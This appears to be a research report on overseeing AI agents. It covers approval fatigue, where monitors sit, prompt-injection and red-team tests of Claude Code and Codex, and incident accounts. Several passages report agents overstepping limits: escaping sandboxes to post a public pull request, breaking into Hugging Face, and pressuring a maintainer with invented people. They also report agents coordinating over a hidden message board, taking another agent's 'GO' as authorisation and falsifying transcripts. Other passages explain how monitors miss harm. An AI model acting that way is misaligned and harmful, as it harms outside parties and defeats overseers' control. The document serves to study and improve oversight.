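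Suppose one action in a 200-action session is dangerous, and a person catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If the agent asks about every action, the person has an 8% chance of catching the dangerous one. If the agent asks only about 20 actions selected by a gate with 90% recall, the chance rises to about 15%. A gate with 50% recall would still do slightly better than asking about every action.

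Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, found a similar pattern in a simulation, where safety was highest when the agent asked for approval on 64% to 72% of its actions. The result follows from assuming that reviewers are perfect until they tire. By Anthropic's figures, even a fresh reviewer misses most of the dangerous actions, so fewer prompts won't solve the problem unless the remaining ones are also easier to judge.

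People are therefore poorly suited to continuous monitoring, and a checkpoint design should send them far fewer events than it sends to a model. In the bug fix, the operator might ask a person to review only the push at step 10. The prompt should then state that the push will start a deployment and that the agent has read a settings file containing a password, so the person doesn't have to reconstruct steps 1 to 9.

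A careful expert may still beat a classifier on a high-stakes system. For example, an engineer may know that a database labelled "test" serves customers, which no reviewer could learn from the transcript. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands in its experiment. The 13.6% is an average for hired testers, so it is weak evidence about people who run the system and would have to repair it.

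However, expertise alone does not ensure careful oversight. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with compromised agents, and technical professionals were no better than other participants at noticing that something was wrong. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did for six of seven types of action.

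None of these experiments tested experts on systems they run themselves, with a few important decisions to make and enough time to make them. Until someone tests that, requiring approval from both the expert and the model is safer for production changes. If the model blocks something harmless, the expert can run the command by hand, which takes more deliberate thought than clicking "approve".

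## Coverage measurements and attack tests

A reviewer can judge only the actions that reach it, whether it is a model or an expert with plenty of time. Auto mode and Auto-review skip some actions by design, and other actions never reach them.

### Which actions reach a control

*guardscope* measures coverage. Its researchers listed 15 routes by which a model's decision can take effect, such as a request to a tool server over the web. They also listed eight placements for a control, counting no control at all as one of them, and worked out which routes each placement checks:

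| Where the control sits | Routes checked | What it can read |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | Nothing |
| At a gateway in front of the tool servers (three versions) | 1 to 3 | The full content of each request |
| Inside the harness (three versions) | 5 | Mostly the tool's name, its arguments and the session so far |
| In the kernel, the core of the operating system | 13 | File paths, network addresses and which process did what |

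These are the routes that a placement always checks. A few others depend on how the operator connects the parts.

Placements that check more routes provide less information about each action. Suppose the agent uses a tool to read a file. A gateway, which relays requests between the agent and its tool servers, receives the whole request, including the tool's name and the file's path. A control in the harness can also identify which turn of the session the request belongs to. A kernel-level control detects only that some process opened the file. It can't identify which tool call caused this, and it also receives events from every other program on the machine. It could enforce a rule that nothing may open a particular settings file, but it has very little information for judging whether the user wanted the agent to open it.

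Five of the 15 routes bypass every control placed above the kernel. Adding a second control above the kernel gives an operator more information about some actions, but still leaves those five unchecked. A kernel-level control always checks four of them, and checks the fifth in some setups. A control in the harness covers the one route that a kernel-level control never can, so the two placements complement each other.

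Most of the classified products use the narrower placements, and gateways are the largest group. Placement also limits continuous monitoring, since a monitor in the harness that inspects every tool call provides continuous coverage only of tool calls.

### Checking the map against the kernel

The researchers then ran 15 test actions in each placement with the controls working. A sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and a program compared that record with the control's own log. An action counted as checked if the control had made a decision about it, and as bypassed if it took effect without one. It counted as prevented if something else stopped it, such as a block on direct network connections.

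The harness replayed the same actions every time without a language model, so differences between placements could not come from changes in an agent's behaviour. Before each measurement, the control had to refuse a forbidden action, because a control that was still starting up would have looked like one with poor coverage.

The results matched the predictions for the routes the researchers tested. With controls in both the harness and a gateway, the system checked all seven tool calls and none of the other eight actions. The kernel-level control, a research system called ActPlane, checked seven of those eight other actions and none of the tool calls. Together, the two setups would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, although the researchers didn't run them together.

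ActPlane's total of seven is well below what a control running in the kernel could reach, because such a control detects only the kinds of event for which someone has installed a check. It is also harder to deploy. ActPlane has to run on the same machine as the agent, and it loaded on only one of the three kernel versions the researchers tried.

The 15 test actions used only four of the 15 routes, so the predictions for the other 11 are based on analysis alone. The totals also don't show how often agents use each route. A gateway that checks a single route could cover most of an agent's work if the agent does nearly everything through tool servers. A control can also misjudge an action it checks.

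EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026) reports a coverage gap at OpenAI, where monitored agents started other workloads that had no monitoring of their own. Evaluations are more prone to such gaps because OpenAI doesn't require monitoring for tests of models comparable to its GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI monitors Codex from the service that handles requests to the model, which the agent doesn't directly control.

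### Gaps and the cost of closing them

The simplest gap in coverage occurs when a harmful event is not on the list of checkpoints. AISI's *How our new Control Red Team is stress-testing frontier monitors* warns that fixed rules for selecting what a monitor sees can leave such a gap. An operator can close it by listing what may go ahead without review and requiring review for everything else.

OpenAI is working towards this for whole workloads, according to EconoTimes. Each category of workload would need a safety case that specifies its monitoring, and a workload without a valid one would stop automatically. Such restrictions also hinder harmless work. When Shavit tried a list of permitted calls, more than a quarter of harmless tasks contained a flagged call, even after read-only tools were exempted. Under OpenAI's plan, a new kind of harmless workload would have to wait until somebody had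 written a safety case for it. A block on direct network connections requires no judgement, but it also stops harmless connections.

A second gap is that what was approved can change before the action runs. The harness can tie the approval to a hash of the approved content, or check again just before the action. Anthropic has added the second kind of check to auto mode, which looks up whether a push would make the code public, because a push that may be harmless in a team's private repository is a leak in a public one. Each lookup adds some delay, and things can still change in the short interval before the action runs. With a hash, even a harmless late edit cancels the approval and triggers another review.

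Harm can also come from a series of steps that are each acceptable, and a monitor that judges each step alone can't be made sensitive enough to catch it. In replays described in *Red-Teaming Multi-Agent Attacks for Loss-of-Control Risks* (2026), a monitor that judged one pending action at a time would have stopped none of 16 human-designed attacks. Its alarm threshold was set to block something in at most 2% of harmless runs, but a lower threshold wouldn't have stopped any of the attacks either.

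*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points to two kinds of monitor that could help. One tracks suspicion as it builds over a session. It needs a memory, and over a long session harmless oddities can add up until they trigger an alarm. The other searches many sessions at once for failures visible only in aggregate. It requires the operator to store and search many logs, and it usually finds the harm after it has happened.

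The last gap is that an agent or an attacker can learn from denials what a reviewer lets through. Codex gives a reason for each denial, and Trębacz and colleagues report that the agent then finds an acceptable alternative more than half the time. But an agent could also use the reason to reword its request and get the same action approved. OpenAI watches for attempts to game the reviewer and limits repeated denials, so an agent gets few tries. It could also withhold the reasons, but agents would then probably find acceptable alternatives less often.

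Operators can also keep changing the monitor and testing it again. AISI tested a monitor that reviews Anthropic's internal coding agents and found weaknesses in every version it tested. Anthropic used the findings to improve later versions. This approach requires people to keep attacking the monitor for as long as it is in use.

### Prompt injections against two products

In July 2026, an outside company called Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code and Codex with 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each run ten times per model. An attack succeeded if it led the agent to do something irreversible that could harm the user, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. Anthropic published the rates, which correspond to these counts if the Claude figures are averages over the same three models:

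| Agent and mode | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models, auto mode | 0 of 2,160 | 0% |
| Three Claude models, permission checks off | 2 of 2,160 | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Full Access | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

The zero successful attacks with auto mode on are very little evidence of how well it works as a checkpoint. Only about two attacks succeeded with it off, so the reviewer had almost nothing left to stop. The Claude models themselves stopped most of the attacks by ignoring the planted instructions. To measure what the reviewer adds, testers would need attacks that get past the model.

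The test is more informative about Auto-review. About 69% fewer attacks succeeded under Auto-review than under Full Access, though some of that reduction may be due to the sandbox, which Full Access also removes.

The reviewer's recall was 99.3% on OpenAI's own synthetic prompt injections, measured over the dangerous requests it received. The 69% covers whole attacks, including any that succeeded without a request for approval. The two sets of attacks also differ, so these figures don't show how much of the gap is due to coverage and how much to the reviewer's judgement.

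Anthropic commissioned the test but had no access to the 72 scenarios beforehand. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model not among those tested. This could have affected the comparison in either direction. Attacks tuned on one Claude model may work better on its successors than on a GPT model, or Anthropic may have fixed the weaknesses the attacks relied on.

Trajectory Labs built the browser connection that both products used, and it lacked the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% figure applies to an earlier version. EconoTimes reports another revision in October.

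Ten runs of one scenario also provide much less evidence than ten independent tests. If the 72 scenarios are a fair sample, the result is compatible with as many as 4% of similar scenarios working against auto mode. Attackers can also choose atypical scenarios. Less than three weeks after Anthropic published the zero result, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) relayed security researcher Johann Rehberger's report of an attack on auto mode that worked 80% of the time.

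### Repairing a monitor after an attack test

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic that aimed both to measure how often auto mode blocks harmful actions and to improve it. Apollo inserted synthetic harmful actions into recordings of real coding sessions and checked whether auto mode would block them. It then gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks, with recommendations, and held back another set.

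Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more context, including whether a repository is public and whether it has uncommitted work. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The set that Apollo withheld is the better guide to new attacks. On that set, the hardened reviewer caught about half of the attacks that the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the original had caught. If the original miss rate there was also 12%, the new rate would be a little under 8% (half of 12%, plus 2% of the other 88%). So the improvement extended beyond the examples that Apollo had shared. But Apollo made both sets, and another team's attacks might have produced a different result.

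Anthropic doesn't report how the hardening affected false positives. It also cautions that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use. Anthropic's earlier tests showed that the miss rate depends heavily on what testers give the reviewer.

The pilot also raised the question of whether a monitor should step in when the agent introduces a risky change or wait until the agent runs or publishes it. Apollo Research notes that stepping in early blocks changes that might never have caused harm, while waiting leaves the monitor only a few chances to act. In the bug fix, this means choosing between a checkpoint that reviews the edit at step 3 and one that reviews the push at step 10.

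Apollo adds that it is harder to be sure what the user has authorised when a task runs for hours or days, because asking again interrupts the work.

### Screening what comes in

An operator can also put a checkpoint where outside content comes in. Auto mode's probe works there, but it only adds a warning. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *ATrust*, go further and try to keep everything that the task doesn't need out of the agent's decisions:

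1. At the start, the system trusts only the user's request.
2. When a tool returns a result, a small model splits it into passages and marks each as related or unrelated to the task, given everything the system has trusted so far.
3. The system condenses the related passages and adds them to the trusted material.
4. The agent uses the trusted material to plan its next action, and the process repeats.

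The small model judges relevance, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack. In the bug fix, it should keep the stranger's description of the date error and drop both a sentence asking the agent to upload the settings file and a harmless remark about the weather.

Zhang and Lu tested this on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks and 560 attack cases. It is harder than AgentDojo because outside content often includes instructions that the agent really does need to follow. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the results were:

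| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| ATrust | 3.6% | 46.2% |
| PIGuard, a filter that looks for malicious text | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL and PIGuard stopped more attacks than ATrust, but they also prevented nearly all of the work. CaMeL completed no AgentDyn tasks even without an attack, which confirms the suspicion that separating planning from untrusted content reduces task completion most when the next step depends on that content. On AgentDojo, CaMeL cut the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed without an attack from 71% to 34%, a much larger loss than earlier reports suggested. However, Zhang and Lu were testing a rival to their own system, and CaMeL may work better with newer agents that are better at planning in code.

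Without attacks, the ATrust defence lowered the agent's task completion rate only slightly, from 45.0% to 43.3%. In tests with GPT-4o, it increased token use by 9% to 16%.

The protection depended heavily on how Zhang and Lu had trained the small model. When they replaced it with an untrained GPT-4o-mini, 23.7% of attacks succeeded. With Qwen3-Coder, more than a hundred times larger than the original, 35.1% did. A screening model has to read planted instructions and may follow them. Without memory, the screener compared each result only with the user's original request, and 14.0% of attacks succeeded, though the agent completed nearly as many tasks.

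The 3.6% success rate also comes from attacks that were not designed to target ATrust. For two kinds of attack that were, Zhang and Lu measured success rates of 8.3% and 12.1%. ATrust still stopped most of these attacks, but the higher rate is more than three times the original 3.6%.

Most of the agents in these tests are old, and some models resist planted instructions fairly well with no defence. For example, only 4.6% of the AgentDyn attacks succeeded against an undefended Claude 3.5 Haiku. Screening also doesn't prevent overeagerness, where the agent exceeds its task without any planted text, so an operator who screens inputs still needs a reviewer for the agent's actions.

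### How hard the testers tried

Control evaluations, which test a monitor against an agent that is trying to do harm, give the clearest measure of how much an attacker's preparation matters. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that one monitor's miss rate rose from under 1% to 23.0% when the attacks were better prepared.

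That difference is more than twice the nine-point gap in recall between full and gated review in the replay by Zhang and colleagues. If one company tests a continuous monitor with simple attacks and another tests a checkpoint monitor with carefully prepared ones, the worse design could easily have the higher published recall. A recall figure means little unless the tester states how strong the attacks were, including how much effort went into them and whether the attackers could practise on the monitor.

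## Whole-session monitors and incident reports

Attack tests measure how a monitor handles planted harm. AI companies also monitor their own agents' ordinary work, where the amount of harm is unknown. As far as GovAI is aware, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published anything about how they review this work afterward.

### Reading every session after it ends

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents that its staff use. After a session ends, GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the whole session, including the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. The monitor can't stop an action that has already run, but the system sends more serious cases to a human reviewer within 30 minutes.

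Over five months, the monitor read tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 led to an alert of moderate severity, or roughly seven a day, which a few people can review with some care. None led to an alert at the highest level. Even if the total was only 10 million, that is one moderate alert per 10,000 trajectories, so the false positive rate at this level can't be much above 0.01%. The gated monitor in the made-up example needed a false positive rate of about 0.08% for half of its alarms to be real.

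The alert counts are much less informative about recall. If one session in 1,000 was harmful, as in the earlier example, ten million sessions would include 10,000 harmful ones, and 1,000 alerts could cover at most a tenth of them. Either serious misbehaviour was much rarer than that or the monitor missed most of it, and the counts are compatible with both.

The absence of top-level alerts has the same problem. If the monitor catches half of the worst cases and four occurred, there is about a 6% chance that it missed all four. If it catches only a tenth and 28 occurred, there is about a 5% chance that it missed them all.

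OpenAI said its monitoring covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. If the share of sessions is similar, at least 10,000 sessions were not monitored. Most of the unmonitored traffic came from custom or local setups, which may also be where unusual behavior occurs.

Reading whole sessions can reveal problems that no list of risky tool calls would include. In one case, a repetitive process asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent began telling its supposed user to delete the folder holding their login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attack. Because the agent only wrote text, a checkpoint monitor that runs on tool calls would have had nothing to inspect.

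A monitor built on the same model as the agent may share its blind spots, or even conceal its misbehavior. OpenAI therefore runs several monitors on each trajectory, including older models.

### Estimating what the monitor misses

To measure a monitor's recall, a company needs a set of harmful sessions found without the monitor. OpenAI said that its monitor had flagged every session that employees reported on their own. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. A monitor could then flag every session they report and still miss most of the subtle cases.

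When AISI studied agents that cheat on evaluations, it identified examples by hand and used them to estimate how many cases its monitor missed. People who search for cheating probably find subtler cases than employees who happen to notice something, but they still find only what a person can recognise. AISI treated the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

A company could instead read a random sample of the sessions that its monitor passed. This avoids the bias towards cases that attract attention, but it takes a lot of reading. If reviewers read 3,000 unflagged sessions and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is harmful. Among 10 million unflagged sessions, up to 10,000 could still be harmful.

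OpenAI and Anthropic use synthetic attacks. The testers know how many there are, so they can count the misses. But an attack has to get through several stages before anybody acts on it. With invented rates for each stage, the result might look like this:

| Stage | Share that gets through | Share of all attacks remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor covers the session | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| The monitor flags it | 90% | 89.9% |
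| Later filters keep the flag | 80% | 71.9% |
| A human reviewer escalates it | 75% | 53.9% |

Besides coverage, GovAI wants companies to publish the share of synthetic attacks that reach a person and the share of those that the person escalates. A company that published only the second share would report 90% here, although only 54% of attacks lead to any action.

With these figures, outsiders could estimate the number of real cases. If reviewers had escalated 20 real cases, dividing by 0.54 would suggest about 37 in total, 17 of which the company missed. If real attacks were harder to recognise than the synthetic ones, and only 20% of them led to escalation, the same 20 cases would imply a total of 100. The estimate depends heavily on how realistic the synthetic attacks are.

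### When each step looks acceptable

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model for which after-the-fact review was not enough. The model can work unattended for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, it took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed. In one session, each of its steps looked acceptable, but it was working towards an outcome that nobody would have approved.

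Many controls on AI assistants at the time judged single actions, blocking forbidden ones and asking the user about sensitive ones. OpenAI states that the use was limited and monitored and that it paused access, but doesn't state what first alerted its staff to the problem or how long this took.

In another case, an agent had instructions to post its results from a public benchmark only to Slack, but the benchmark's own instructions asked for a pull request on GitHub. The agent spent about an hour finding a way past its sandbox and then opened a public pull request. A reviewer who knew about the Slack-only instruction could have recognised the problem from the pull request alone and refused it.

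OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but this did not undo the disclosure, because other participants had already seen the pull request and six later record submissions cited it.

OpenAI then built a monitor that checks the trajectory as it grows for signs that the agent is getting around a user's restriction or a safety boundary. If the monitor finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can look through the agent's actions and let the agent continue if the alarm was false. This falls between blocking and after-the-fact review, because the earlier steps have already run but the agent must wait before taking the next one.

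The case is good evidence that a monitor needs a long memory, but weaker evidence that it needs to run at every step, since a checkpoint reviewer with the whole log might also have recognised the sequence.

OpenAI doesn't state how often the new monitor reads the trajectory. In sessions that last days or weeks, that frequency largely determines how much compute the monitor needs and how many actions the agent can take before the monitor detects a problem.

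The design also relies on the user to judge the alarm, and users approve nearly everything that agents ask for. They may take a pause more seriously than an ordinary permission prompt if pauses are rare and come with a reason. OpenAI has published no data on what users do after a pause.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI reran the model on a small set of internal tasks where it had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. Zhang and colleagues had replayed fixed recordings, whereas OpenAI used new runs, so the agent could react to the monitor. However, the agent didn't always attempt the same misbehaviour again.

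OpenAI published no catch rate, no false alarm rate and no number of cases, so outsiders can't compare this monitor with any of the others. It did describe some of the misses:

- The agent started a second Codex session with permission checks off when it didn't need to.
- The agent logged in to other machines belonging to its user for no good reason, and tried unsuccessfully to log in to colleagues' machines.
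- The agent ran a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on its machine. The command timed out.

The last two were mild partly by luck. If the command had run, the same miss might have destroyed hours of work. An operator who grades misses by the harm that resulted will underrate a monitor's failures, so it is better to grade misses by the harm the action could have caused.

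OpenAI restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had not observed any serious circumvention since. The monitor may be only part of the reason, because OpenAI had also trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has kept tuning them to reduce unnecessary interruptions, so false alarms were evidently common enough to be a nuisance.

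### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. On the same day, its security staff found evidence that other OpenAI agents were behind a break-in at Hugging Face.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. They were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access. OpenAI had left out most of the safeguards it uses in its products, including Auto-review, to measure what the models could do. Its monitors of agents' reasoning did not run on these tests either. OpenAI did have ordinary security software that watched network traffic and the use of login credentials.

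That software raised several alarms, as the dates in the technical report from OpenAI show:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool flags agents scanning the internal network. On-call staff trace this to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, an alert leads staff to discover that agents have taken over an internal package server. They take it offline and rebuild it |
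| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual requests involving credentials inside OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and blocks ExploitGym from running |

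The alarm that led OpenAI to stop the tests came 11 days after the agents got back online and eight days after the break-in began. The agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems triggered it, and those attacks had played no part in the break-in. Hugging Face had discovered the break-in first.

The first security alert came in June, two weeks before the break-in. It flagged a real problem, and staff traced it to the right test but let the test continue. A more sensitive monitor would not have helped unless staff had also responded differently. A company that counted only alerts would score the June alert as a success. That is a good reason to adopt GovAI's proposal to report what reviewers do with the attacks they receive.

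A team at the company had noticed the message board in May, but the leaders handling the July outage did not know about it or understand how much the agents were communicating. They fixed the server, and within days the agents found another way to communicate.

OpenAI has since changed how it responds to alarms. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page somebody at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The June responders had not established that their alarm was false, so they should have paused the test if the new rule had applied to that alert.

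The agents needed just under 13 hours to get from running code on a single Hugging Face worker to administrator access on several clusters, so stopping them after an hour would probably have prevented most of that escalation. But an hour is far too slow to stop a single command that deletes a database. The rule also makes false alarms more disruptive, because any alarm that staff can't explain within half an hour interrupts an experiment.

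OpenAI now requires reasoning to be monitored whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. It estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is plausible because the agents were often open about what they were doing, and one wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized".

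However, OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve the monitor's recall on this type of behaviour. The estimate therefore shows that the monitor can recognise a case its developers had already studied. OpenAI also found in preliminary experiments that Auto-review, which doesn't check actions that stay inside the sandbox, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session it tested. Neither result shows how many false alarms staff would have had to handle in the same weeks.

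The 99.9% coverage figure was for internal coding traffic, which did not include these evaluations. By August, OpenAI was describing its coverage of internal coding agents before the incident as "a significant majority", a looser claim. Readers can't tell whether the two statements refer to different totals. A single coverage figure means little unless the company states which deployments it includes.

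### What outside investigators found

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a second account of what the agents did. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. This was too much for three people to read, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis, though they describe these AI agents as often unreliable.

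They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack, many after recognising that it was outside their task. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not examine how OpenAI detected or responded to the incident, so the dates of the alarms and the reasons for the delay come from OpenAI alone.

An attack by hundreds of agents is hard to detect for a monitor that reads one session at a time, because each session contains only part of the work. One agent might find a password, another might test it, and a third might use it. The monitor could still flag sessions in which an agent wrote that it was doing something unauthorised, but it would need to connect the sessions to discover how large the attack was.

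The message board was also a trust boundary, but nobody had listed it as one because the agents were not supposed to be able to communicate. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it thought it shouldn't harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. A reviewer that accepts permission only from the user, as auto mode's does, should have rejected the "GO" message as authorisation, but only if it knew that another agent had sent it.

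Whole-session monitors also depend on an accurate log. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, while OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read. The two findings may be about different records.

### The incident at AISI

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar case in Britain, which happened a few days after OpenAI stopped its tests. Agents in a cybersecurity exercise had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took action outside its task against real people or organisations.

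In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the attempts caused real harm.

AISI had given these agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. They never broke out of their sandbox. If an operator treats the whole internet as trusted, an agent can contact a stranger without triggering a checkpoint, and better containment can't fix this weakness in checkpoint monitoring.

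No monitor was reading the agents' sessions as they ran. AISI relied on general security monitoring of its network. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and on the morning of 28 July the network monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team started reading the agent's record within minutes of the alert, and within an hour AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

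AISI responded much faster than OpenAI had, but it was fortunate that the agent used Tor, because the same actions over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. AISI concluded that monitoring designed for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

AISI's systems missed the problem, but an outside checkpoint, the maintainer's code review, caught it. The maintainer knew the project and had a clear decision to make. One success isn't enough to estimate a catch rate, but the experiments on human approvers didn't test this kind of expert review.

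AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations and promised tighter internet controls, better-designed tasks, and monitoring that can flag or block actions as they happen. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it had made these changes by 1 October and could resume most of its work.

A monitor can work in real time without being continuous, that is, without inspecting every action. A real-time monitor that reviewed only attempts to create an account, send a message or publish code might have caught this agent on its first attempt. However, somebody would have had to specify those events beforehand, and AISI had not expected agents to act against real people.

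### From incidents to rates

The two incidents show that capable agents can take serious unsanctioned actions for days while general security software is running, but they don't show how often this happens.

AISI does report its total number of runs, so rates can be calculated for its exercise. Nine of the 10 runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5, a rate of 21%, and one was among the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol, a rate of 3%. But the runs were not independent, because some agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online. One agent's behaviour could therefore raise the count for later runs.

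The conditions were also unusual. AISI had asked for the developers' safeguards to be off, and in some runs an error in the prompt led the agent to believe the challenge had no permitted solution. OpenAI's agents faced a similar situation. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. An agent fixing an ordinary bug has much less reason to look for a way around its limits.

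OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked. This suggests that extra monitoring would be worthwhile when an agent seems stuck. An operator could trigger closer review after signs such as repeated failures or an unusually long session.

The reports are also subject to a selection effect, since both organisations learned of the incidents because something eventually set off an alarm. Misbehaviour that set off no alarm would not have been reported. To look for such cases, AISI began auditing its earlier evaluations, and OpenAI ran improved monitors over millions of old training and evaluation runs. OpenAI found that one of the models had increasingly probed its surroundings during training, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents had also become more common.

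Rereading old logs this way is another way to estimate what a monitor misses. If a better monitor finds 50 cases in sessions that the old one passed, the old one missed at least 50. This method requires the company to keep its logs, and both monitors may still miss the same cases.

Neither incident shows whether checkpoint or continuous monitoring is better, because no monitor of either kind was reading the agents' work. In OpenAI's case, the clearest failures were missing coverage and a slow human response, and both could happen with either design.

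### Less reasoning to read

The kind of reasoning that made the Hugging Face attack easy to recognise afterwards may not be available in future. In December 2026, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening. As one measure of this, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, says that GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The best model tested earlier reached 6 minutes.

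OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models can do more reasoning without writing it down if they are better at predicting text or have certain changes to their architecture. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. It cautions that its measures are imperfect, and a model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its plans during a long task.

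If a monitor relies on reasoning, the change could lower its recall without anybody noticing, because operators would only see fewer alerts. Five quiet months in 2025 and 2026 are therefore weak evidence of how the same monitor would perform on a newer agent. Operators can check by repeating their synthetic attacks with each new model and hiding the reasoning from the monitor in some tests. If recall falls sharply in those tests, they need a monitor that can work from actions alone, or another signal such as an activation readout.
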